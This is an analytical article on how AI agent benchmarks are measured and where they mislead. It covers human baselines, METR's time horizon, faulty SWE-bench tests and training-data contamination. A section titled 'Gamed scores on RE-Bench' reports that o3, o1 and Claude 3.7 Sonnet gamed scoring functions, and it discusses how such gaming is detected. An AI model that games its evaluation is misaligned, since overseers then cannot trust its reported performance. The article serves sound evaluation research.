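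o3 was closer to the human level than 40% suggests. Many of the people must also have scored below their own average, and if their scores were spread evenly around it, about half of them did. A typical participant would then have passed only about 50% of the time.

### How the terms of the comparison change the result

The human score on PaperBench comes from the best of three attempts, while o1's is an average over repeated runs. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. On the full benchmark, o1's average score had a standard error of 0.7 points over three runs of 20 papers. If its results on different papers vary independently, the standard deviation for a single paper is about

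0.7 × √3 × √20 ≈ 5.4 points

The best of three draws from a normal distribution is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Taking the best of three attempts would therefore add about 4.6 points to o1's score and bring it to about 31%, still ten points below the human score.

The 41.4% is not a good estimate of how an average PhD researcher would score, however. Two of the three attempts at each paper ended after a week, and participants worked on papers that suited them. A researcher assigned a paper at random would probably have scored lower.

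Kwa and colleagues warn that access to AI tools may have raised the human scores on RE-Bench, and it may have done the same on PaperBench. A human baseline set with AI tools also changes as the tools improve. A participant who repeated the PaperBench experiment today could give the whole paper to an agent, correct its mistakes and score at least as well as the agent alone. Comparing those two scores would show whether a researcher still adds anything to an agent's work, but testing whether an agent can do a researcher's work requires a comparison with people who have no AI help.

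METR offers its contractors bonuses for completing a task and for doing so faster than others. Kwa and colleagues found that this encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. In the same study, o3's success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues consider the human figure artificially low because of the payment scheme, so these results don't necessarily show that o3 had overtaken skilled professionals.

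Forty-eight hours of human replication work would cost $4,800 at $100 an hour, the rate Starace and colleagues assumed for human graders. The same money would buy twelve 12-hour runs by o1 at about $400 each. On the same assumptions as before, the best of the twelve would score about 35%, still below the human score. The human work would cost less if people were paid only for active work, because some of the 48 hours were unattended computing time.

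On METR's tasks, the agents were much cheaper than people. Kwa and colleagues assumed that an engineer costs $143.61 an hour and found that over 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have cost. This comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs and of checking the results. METR's maintainers needed an average of 3.5 minutes to judge a proposed fix, so an agent saves them little time on an issue they could fix themselves in five minutes.

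### Kaggle ranks as a standard

MLE-bench compares agents with thousands of people who competed years ago, using the methods of the time. An agent's medal in an old contest may therefore be due more to better public tools and models than to the agent's skill. A comparison with engineers who attempt the contest now would be the most informative, because they would have the same advantage, but the old leaderboards don't include them.

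Other differences favour the contestants. They could see their public scores. According to Chan and colleagues, many also used their own hardware, which could be better than the agent's single A10, although Kaggle's free graphics processor is weaker. People also choose which contests to enter, whereas an agent has to attempt all 75. It is hard to say which side benefits more overall.

A Kaggle rank also compares an agent only with the people who entered. Beating the median team doesn't mean an agent is better than the median engineer, because some teams may have been beginners or have made little effort. Medal winners are a better standard of skill, but they are different people in each contest.

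On crowded leaderboards, a tiny difference decides who gets a medal. In three of the 22 contests in MLE-bench Lite, there is very little difference between the top score and the median. The rebuilt test sets add to the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median team had an accuracy of 99.0%, that bronze required 99.2% and that the new test set has 1,000 examples. The standard error of the agent's measured accuracy is about

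√(0.99 × 0.01 / 1,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

An agent as good as the median team would win a medal about one time in three. All teams in the original contest had the same test examples, so an unusually easy set would have raised everyone's score and left the ranking much the same. When only the agent gets new examples, an easy set raises only the agent's score. Ranks are more reliable when the scores are spread out and the agent's score is far from the medal threshold.

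### METR's time horizon

A success rate alone doesn't show how difficult the tasks would be for people. METR combines success rates with human working times in a measure called the time horizon. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take to complete tasks on which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

Kwa and colleagues calculated it from 170 tasks: 66 that take people seconds, 97 from METR's HCAST collection (mostly software tasks that take from a minute to many hours) and the seven from RE-Bench. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, which is less affected by a single very slow attempt than an ordinary average. Agents attempted each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

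METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the task's length, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the probability is 50%. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results, and gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones.

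Suppose that an agent has a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, with natural logarithms. The curve then predicts these success rates:

| Length of task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The 80% time horizon in this example is a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Someone who needs reliable work can therefore expect it only on tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon, which is the usual figure.

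METR assigns every RE-Bench task a length of eight hours because people used the available time to improve their score and never "completed" a problem. RE-Bench supplied about half of the tasks of eight hours or more in the original set, so it strongly influenced the upper end of the curve.

The choice of pass mark also affects the measured time horizon. When Kwa and colleagues used graded scores instead of passes and fails, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose from about one hour to nearly two. They consider the higher figure too generous because, on most tasks, an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than matching people half the time.

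### What a time horizon means

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people with little knowledge of the project, so the fair comparison is with a new employee or a freelancer. Experienced staff could often do the same work in much less time.

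An agent with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR looked at how GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Much of a task's difficulty for an agent evidently depends on things other than its length.

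An experiment by Kwa and colleagues shows this clearly. They took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the instructions vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for those words, found nothing because the file had a slightly different name, and guessed. The vaguer instructions led it to search more widely.

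Inaccurate human times can also distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues also calculated horizons from SWE-bench Verified, using the reviewers' time estimates. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. The estimates were too low for easy tasks, which made weak models look weaker than they were and progress look faster. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about every 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024.

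### The latest values and the 16-hour limit

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from a revised set of 228 tasks. The table gives 50% time horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
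| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected the measurements, so the January values are only approximate.

The trend is more certain than any single value, because a set of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts the horizons of all models in the same direction. Over the whole period since 2019, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. On the revised tasks, it doubled every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The doubling times for the same periods were longer on the original tasks, at 165 and 109 days.

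METR has since added newer models, including an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, when it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks around that length, including some that the agent fails. The original tasks went up to about 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the revised set as nearly saturated, meaning the best agents could already do most of it.

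Only 31 of the 228 revised tasks take people eight hours or more. If all 31 took exactly eight hours and β were again 0.86, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours should pass about 20 of them, and an agent with a horizon of 32 hours about 24. A few lucky runs or faulty tasks could therefore change the result by four tasks, enough to double or halve the estimated horizon.

The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 and uses estimates for the rest. Even the measured times may be too short, because METR counts only the people who succeeded, often fewer than half on longer tasks. If the real lengths are greater, METR underestimates the horizons of the strongest agents. For better measurements, METR would have to pay skilled professionals to complete tasks that take several days, and would often need other experts to grade the results.

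## When the grader is wrong: flawed tests and gamed scores

All of these scores, including the time horizons, depend on the grader being right. A grader that rejects correct work makes the agent's score too low, and one that accepts incorrect work makes it too high.

The two errors can cancel out. Suppose an agent correctly solves 250 of 500 tasks, and the tests wrongly reject a tenth of its correct patches and wrongly accept a tenth of its incorrect ones. It loses 25 tasks and gains 25, so its score of 50% is correct even though 50 of the verdicts are wrong. As with PaperBench's judge, such errors lower the scores of strong agents because they have more correct work to reject.

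SWE-bench is prone to both errors because its tests come from pull requests. OpenAI points out in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that programmers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. A programmer who has already written a fix has little reason to ask whether the tests would reject a different correct fix or accept a wrong one.

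### Correct fixes that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, chosen because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. The counts in the table are calculated from OpenAI's percentages.

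| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require one particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they check for features the task never mentions | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other serious faults | 7 | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 56 | 40.6% |

The task pylint-4551 has tests that are too narrow. Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, includes a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user asked for these diagrams to show the data types that programmers had written in their code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human programmer created as part of the fix, but that name does not appear in the user's issue. If the agent does not create a function with that name, Python cannot load the test file and the agent fails, even if its diagrams are correct. The developers who screened Verified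 for OpenAI were supposed to catch tests like this, but they missed this one.

In sympy-18199, the tests check more than the task describes. SymPy, an algebra library, has a function that finds the numbers whose nth power leaves a given remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it sometimes missed zero as a solution. The pull request fixed this bug and two other issues, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only the description of this bug. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

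The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because o3 had trouble with them. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, and OpenAI did not audit 362 of the 500. Few of the unaudited tasks can have tests that reject most correct fixes, since o3 passed them consistently. But more of them may have tests that accept wrong fixes, because o3 would be more likely to pass such tasks every time, and OpenAI would then have left them out of the audit. The 16.4% is already well above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

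### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and in July 2026 it published an audit of Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the attempts of several models, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways:

- AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and study the surrounding code, which sometimes settles a question that the instructions leave open. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
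- Five experienced engineers examined each task. They had to form their own opinion from the instructions, tests and gold patch before they could consult the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's overall estimate is that about 30% of the tasks are broken. It sorted the faults into four categories:

| Fault | Likely effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests require details that the instructions leave open | Too low |
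| Underspecified instructions omit something the tests check | Too low |
| Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests | Too low |
| Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature | Too high |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from Open Library in which the instructions specify one space but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

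The reviewers agreed least about lenient tests. The engineers named them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with only 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Lenient tests are harder to notice than overly strict ones, because a reviewer has to think of a wrong patch that would pass, while a strict test leaves reasonable patches that failed as evidence. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so those may include more broken tasks of either kind.

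Agents can pass some broken tasks. The best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and it could not have exceeded 70% if 30% of the tasks had been unsolvable. In some broken tasks, incomplete work passes the tests, and in others an agent can guess what the tests require.

The audit also changes how to interpret the first results on Pro. In 2025, the best models scored about 23% on Pro and over 70% on Verified, and Deng and colleagues concluded that there was a critical gap between what agents could do and what real software work demands. Broken tasks can explain only part of the low Pro scores. The best agent of 2026 still fails about 20% of the tasks, and even if all of those were impossible, they would account for about 20 of the 77 points that the 2025 models missed. The share could be larger if newer agents passed some impossible tasks by copying or remembering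 the answers.

OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of Pro and has not named a replacement.

### How many fixes do strict tests reject?

OpenAI's reviewers read the tasks but did not measure how much the faults lowered scores. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had language models look for unfair tests in every task of both benchmarks, then estimated the effect on Verified scores. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol the instructions and hidden tests for each task, without the gold patch, and asked whether every reasonable fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no.

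Aggarwal and Hu tested the method on 206 tasks that had been labeled unfair or fair based on earlier evidence. It caught 89% of the unfair tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. Most of the 206 tasks were clear cases, so the method probably makes more mistakes on borderline ones.

The two models flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of the public tasks in Pro. In one flagged Verified task, a date field in Django crashes when someone submits an enormous year. Resolving the issue only requires stopping the crash, but the hidden test also requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A fix that returns the date as submitted, which is how Django already handles other invalid dates, would fail.

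The 30 highest-scoring agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. This could be because the flagged tasks are harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite the tests for those tasks to accept other reasonable fixes. They used a rewritten test only if it failed on the unrepaired code and passed with the gold patch and with patches that had passed before. They regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the FAIL_TO_PASS tests, and 61% passed.

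Some of those patches may be wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them.

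Given the choice of whether to loosen the tests, Claude Opus 5.5 left them unchanged for all 79 of these tasks. It loosened the tests for 82 of the 108 flagged tasks without seeing the judges' comments, and 49% of the patches that had failed then passed. This supports the original flags, but the evidence is not independent, because the model had also been one of the judges.

If every patch that passed the loosened tests were correct, each of the top 30 agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks (median 45, or 9 percentage points), and 28 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits. The true effect is probably several points smaller, but still large enough to matter when the leading agents have similar scores.

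### Wrong fixes that pass

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) were the first to study wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench. They read one agent's accepted patches and found that some had passed only because the tests were weak. Reading patches is slow, so later researchers used language models to write additional tests.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new tests and ran them on both the gold patch and the agents' accepted patches. When the results differed, two of the researchers judged whether the original tests were inadequate. One task, from the plotting library seaborn, involves fitting a curve to data with missing values. The original test covers only cases where the x and y values are missing together. IBM's agent passed it with a patch that raises an error if only x is missing.

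Yu, Zhu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in Verified. They also found that the grading program, which reads test results from a text log, misread some entries, for example when a test's name and result were on different lines. As a result, 271 tasks had errors in their lists of required tests. After correcting both problems, the researchers rejected 169 patches that had counted as successes. The leading agent's score fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, level with the second-place agent.

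Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 accepted patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, and the agents' scores fell by an average of 4.5 points.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests that either the agent's patch or the gold patch would pass, but not both. The model succeeded for 29.6% of the accepted patches. In one case, SymPy was rejecting ordinary points on a plane with the message that imaginary coordinates are not permitted. The human programmer corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever a certain option was off, so SymPy then accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

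A patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. They could not decide about the other 51 because the issues did not specify the behavior on which the patches differed. Counting only the definite errors, they estimated that 11.0% of accepted patches are wrong, which raises the agents' scores by about 6 points. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. Better tests can narrow this range only if someone decides what the issues should have required.

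Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) produced the highest estimate of the three in *SWE-ABS*. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code near the gold patch that the original tests didn't cover. They also had it write incorrect patches that could pass the existing tests, then add tests to catch them. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had previously been counted as correct. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

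| Study of Verified | Patches found to be wrong | Average drop in score | Changes of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) | 169 | Not reported; 1.4 points for the leader | 11 of 45 agents |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | About 11% of those accepted (estimate) | About 6 points | Not reported |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) | 20% of those accepted | 14.6 points | All 30 agents |

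The estimates differ partly because newer language models write more thorough tests. The *UTBoost* tests rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches when Yu, Cao and colleagues applied them. Another likely reason is how the studies handle details that the issue leaves open. Wang and colleagues declined to judge most of these cases, whereas a test has to pass or fail every patch.

One of Yu, Cao and colleagues' examples is debatable. A Django task asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. Their new test uses a number as the password instead of text, and it rejects 25 patches that had been accepted. The gold patch converts the number to text, but the issue as they summarise it does not mention numeric passwords. The new test may therefore be too strict in the same way as the tests OpenAI criticised.

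To guard against this, Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks. Before calculating the results, they corrected the tests for 53 tasks, which were tied too closely to the gold patch. They also studied 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Most of the rejections are therefore probably justified, but the 20% figure is best treated as a high estimate until other researchers have checked it.

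Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. On a sample of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, strengthening the tests lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

Strict tests may therefore lower the leading agents' scores on Verified by up to about 9 points, while lenient tests may raise them by about 15. The average score could be roughly right, or several points too high. The ranking is less trustworthy, because each kind of correction changed the rank of nearly all of the top 30 agents.

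### Gamed scores on RE-Bench

An agent may also earn a high score without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. This is a particular problem on RE-Bench, where agents can usually see their scores and try to raise them.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3 gamed the score in tests before its release. o3 did so in 0.7% of its runs on METR's HCAST tasks, although METR may have missed some cases, and in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it gamed the score in every run. METR noticed similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

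METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may also have prompted o3 to try. But RE-Bench tasks are also harder than most HCAST tasks, and METR used a different scaffold for them, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

Gamed runs can distort RE-Bench's average more than a pass rate, because a normalised score has no upper limit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes ten runs at a task. Seven are honest and score 0.5 each, and three are gamed and score 3.0 each. The result depends on what the evaluator does with the gamed runs:

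| Treatment of the three gamed runs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Accept their scores | 1.25 |
| Leave them out | 0.50 |
| Count them as 0 | 0.35 |

Accepting the gamed scores makes the agent look better than the reference solution, although none of its honest runs came close. Leaving the gamed runs out assumes that the agent would have done as well in them as in its honest runs, which may be too generous if the agent tends to game the score when it is stuck. Counting the gamed runs as zero, the score of the starting solution, makes sense for measuring how much useful work the agent delivers. A safety team may learn more from the honest runs, since an agent that games the score in one run may still be able to solve the task properly in another.

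Taking the best of several runs makes the problem worse. If an agent games 30% of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 is gamed is

1 − 0.7¹⁶ ≈ 99.7%

If 0.7% of runs were gamed, as on HCAST, the chance of at least one gamed run in 16 would be about 11%. Gamed runs often have the highest scores, so a best-of-16 result on RE-Bench may well come from one unless someone checks the top runs.

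On SWE-bench, hidden tests make this kind of gaming harder, but they may not be enough to detect it. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares three ways of catching reward hacking in programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model that judges the work, and a check for changes to the test files. The language model was highly effective in clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Ambiguous cases remain difficult, and people would probably also disagree about which of them count as cheating.

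### What better grading would cost

The easiest way to improve SWE-bench is to run all of a project's existing tests, as Wang and colleagues recommend. This requires no new tests, but someone has to exclude existing ones that only check style, such as spaces at the ends of lines.

Writing extra tests with a language model is also cheap. Yu, Zhu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per task, plus 300 hours of computing time to run the tests. Their method improved the tests for only a few tasks, so Yu, Cao and colleagues put its cost at $80 per improved task. Yu, Cao and colleagues' own method cost $4.98 per improved task, or about $1,250 for the 251 tasks it improved. These figures leave out the researchers' time, which included inspecting the tests for all 500 tasks.

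When tests are too strict, a benchmark's maintainers can loosen them or add the missing details to the instructions. With only 110 requests to a language model, Aggarwal and Hu got usable new tests for 93 of 108 flagged tasks, and the model left the other 15 unchanged. However, some of the new tests were too loose. One accepts any file path containing "pylint", including clearly wrong ones. Adding details to the instructions, as Scale AI did for Pro, avoids this but leaves the agent fewer decisions to make. The added details can also contradict the tests, as in the Open Library example.

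Expert review takes much more work. OpenAI's audit of 138 Verified tasks took at least 828 individual reviews, and the engineers' part of the Pro audit took 1,430. Language models can narrow down the tasks that need review, as OpenAI's filter did, but people still have to decide the difficult cases.

Any of these changes also makes new scores incomparable with old ones. This is fairly easy to fix for SWE-bench, because many developers publish their agents' patches and anyone can grade them again. For RE-Bench, someone has to read the records of old runs to find the gamed ones, which is possible only if the developer kept the records.

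It is better to prevent such faults when building a benchmark. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist based on two conditions:

- *Task validity*: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- *Outcome validity*: the grader gives a positive result if and only if the agent has completed the task.

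The pylint task violates outcome validity, because an agent can do what the user asked and still fail. A task whose solution the agent can find in the project's files violates task validity, because copying the solution requires no skill in repairing software. The checklist's third part covers reporting, because readers need to know a benchmark's remaining weaknesses to interpret its scores.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes how one benchmark for scientific machine learning applies the checklist. The tested agent cannot reach the test data. A second agent calculates the score with a standard program instead of the tested agent's own code, and a third reads the record of every run to look for gaming. The researchers compared the third agent's verdicts with human judgement. They also ran a pilot study and closed the shortcuts it exposed. The main item still missing is a human baseline.

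OpenAI now wants experienced software developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, and cites its own GDPval as an example of this approach. Experts write GDPval's tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI admits takes a lot of resources. SWE-bench's creators could turn thousands of old pull requests into tasks with very little human work, whereas a benchmark like GDPval needs an expert's time for every new task and a reviewer's time for every answer.

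## When the answer is already known or within reach: contamination and leakage

A grader can correctly accept a patch that the agent copied. *Contamination* means that the benchmark's problems or solutions were in the model's training data. *Answer leakage* means that the agent can find the answer in a file or on a website during the run. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, points out that leakage can affect even tasks newer than the model, because an agent with internet access can look up a recently published fix.

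Knowing a library well is different from contamination and leakage. An engineer who has used Django for ten years legitimately knows roughly where its validators are. But models learn Django's layout from the same public pages that contain the fixes, so legitimate knowledge is hard to separate from contamination.

### A parameter from a later version

The task django__django-14725 is to add a way to stop a set of web forms from creating new records. The hidden tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had learned the name from Django's release notes. In its reasoning, the model dated `edit_only` to around Django 4.1 or 4.2, recognized that the code it was working on might be older, and chose to implement the parameter.

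Release notes are ordinary documentation, and a programmer building a website with Django 4.1 should know about `edit_only`, but the programmer who wrote the fix had to choose that name. CAISI counts information as leaked if it would not be available in the real situation the benchmark imitates. The same criterion applies to what a model remembers. A model can legitimately know how Django's forms worked before the fix, but knowing what the fix added is contamination, even if it has never seen the benchmark or the patch.

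OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, mostly because an agent can't work out what their tests require. These tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so solving them added about six percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by lucky guesses.

### How OpenAI probed for memory

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in Verified. It gave GPT-5 the task's ID number, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. GPT-5 could change the instructions and the question, and write the beginning of the other model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the answer contained, and graded the contamination from "none" to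 "strong". In the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the examples that the company published.

All three models remembered something about at least some tasks, but the published examples differ in what they prove:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the username task and produced both corrected patterns, with the right file and line numbers. This is clear evidence that it had seen the fix.
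- Claude Opus 4.5 received the topic of an issue in Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function and quoted a comment word for word. The gold patch deletes that comment and the code below it, so Claude had recalled the code as it was before the fix, which an agent would find in the repository anyway.
- GPT-5.2 received most of an issue's title, which asked Django not to query its database when the username is missing. It produced the line that the gold patch adds, including a check for a missing password that the hint had not mentioned. But it put the line too early in the function, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Submitted like that, the patch would break logins on some websites.

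OpenAI did not publish a count of contaminated tasks for Verified or for SWE-bench Pro, where the same probe found less.

Contamination inflates a score by the difference between the model's actual score and the score it would have had without seeing the answers. A model's ability to recite a patch doesn't measure that difference. A model that can recite a two-line fix might have found it without help, in which case its score is not inflated. Another model may be unable to recite anything but still have memorized the one parameter name it needs to pass. How much a model recites also depends on how skilfully the evaluator prompts it.

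### Estimates of the effect

The ideal way to measure contamination would be to train the same model twice, once with the benchmark's answers and once without, but this is far too expensive for a leading model. Researchers instead compare a model's scores on tasks it has probably seen with its scores on tasks it probably hasn't, or they disguise familiar tasks.

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the text of an issue and the name of the project, but no code or file names, and asked which file needed fixing. In a second test, with eight models, they removed from a file the functions that the gold patch changes and asked each model to write them again. They measured how many of the model's five-token sequences also occur in the human version. The table gives results for the model with the highest score on Verified in each test.

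| Source of the tasks | o3 names the right file | The same, where the issue mentions no file paths or imports | Overlap of Claude 4 Opus's functions with the human version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised both particular tasks and the 12 projects. The results for file names may instead reflect clearer issue descriptions, because OpenAI's reviewers had removed vague issues from Verified, and a clear description makes it easier to tell which file is at fault. Clear descriptions are less likely to explain why Claude reproduced so much of the human code, but a fix usually changes only a few lines of a function, so the output of a model that had seen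 only the old version would also overlap heavily with the fixed one. Claude's functions were closer to the fixed version than to the faulty one, but only by a few percentage points.

In a third test, the models saw only the code just before the faulty lines and had to continue it. The share of Verified tasks in which they exactly reproduced at least one of the human changes ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus. Many of those changes are a single line that a good programmer might write independently, and Liang and colleagues did not run this test on newer tasks for comparison. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) used a similar file-finding test and reports that models did six times better on Verified than on its comparison tasks.

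These tests measure memory but not how it affects the share of issues an agent resolves. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured that effect by disguising the projects in Verified. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), changed the order of functions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. A program translated between the real and invented names while the agent worked, so the usual hidden tests could grade the patch.

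| Model | Original projects | Disguised projects | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

In the three models tested with each change separately, new names alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and reworded issues lowered them by at most 2. The agents used over 80% of their extra actions to navigate the code. In one Django task, the agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

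The disguise probably removes the benefit of legitimate knowledge as well as that of memorised answers. An experienced Django programmer would also work more slowly if someone renamed every class. The 6 to 14 points are therefore an estimate of how much familiarity with these projects helps, and contamination in the strict sense may account for only part of it. The disguise could also miss some contamination, because a model that remembers what a fix does could still apply it under the new names.

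Chen, Yang and colleagues also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.3% of them with and without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise does not make tasks harder in itself. The sample is too small to settle the matter. GPT-5.4-mini had lost about a quarter of its score on Verified, and a loss of a quarter here would be only about 4 points, or five tasks. The standard error of a score of 17.3% on 110 tasks is

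√(0.173 × 0.827 / 110) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

The new tasks are probably harder, so comparing scores by date alone would suggest a much larger effect. GPT-5.4-mini scored 29.5 points higher on Verified than on the new tasks, and it still scored 18 points higher when the projects were disguised. A drop from old tasks to new ones is therefore poor evidence of contamination unless the two sets are equally difficult.

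### Familiar contests in MLE-bench

Kaggle's contests are also public, and winners often explain their methods in discussion posts. Chan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o did better at contests it knew more about. They measured how familiar its base model was with a text by the average probability that it gave to each token, given the ones before:

familiarity = (1/n) Σᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the i-th of the text's n tokens. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. For each contest, Chan and colleagues averaged the familiarity of the main page and the five most popular discussion posts. They found no correlation between this average and the agent's result, measured on a scale from the example submission's score to the gold-medal score.

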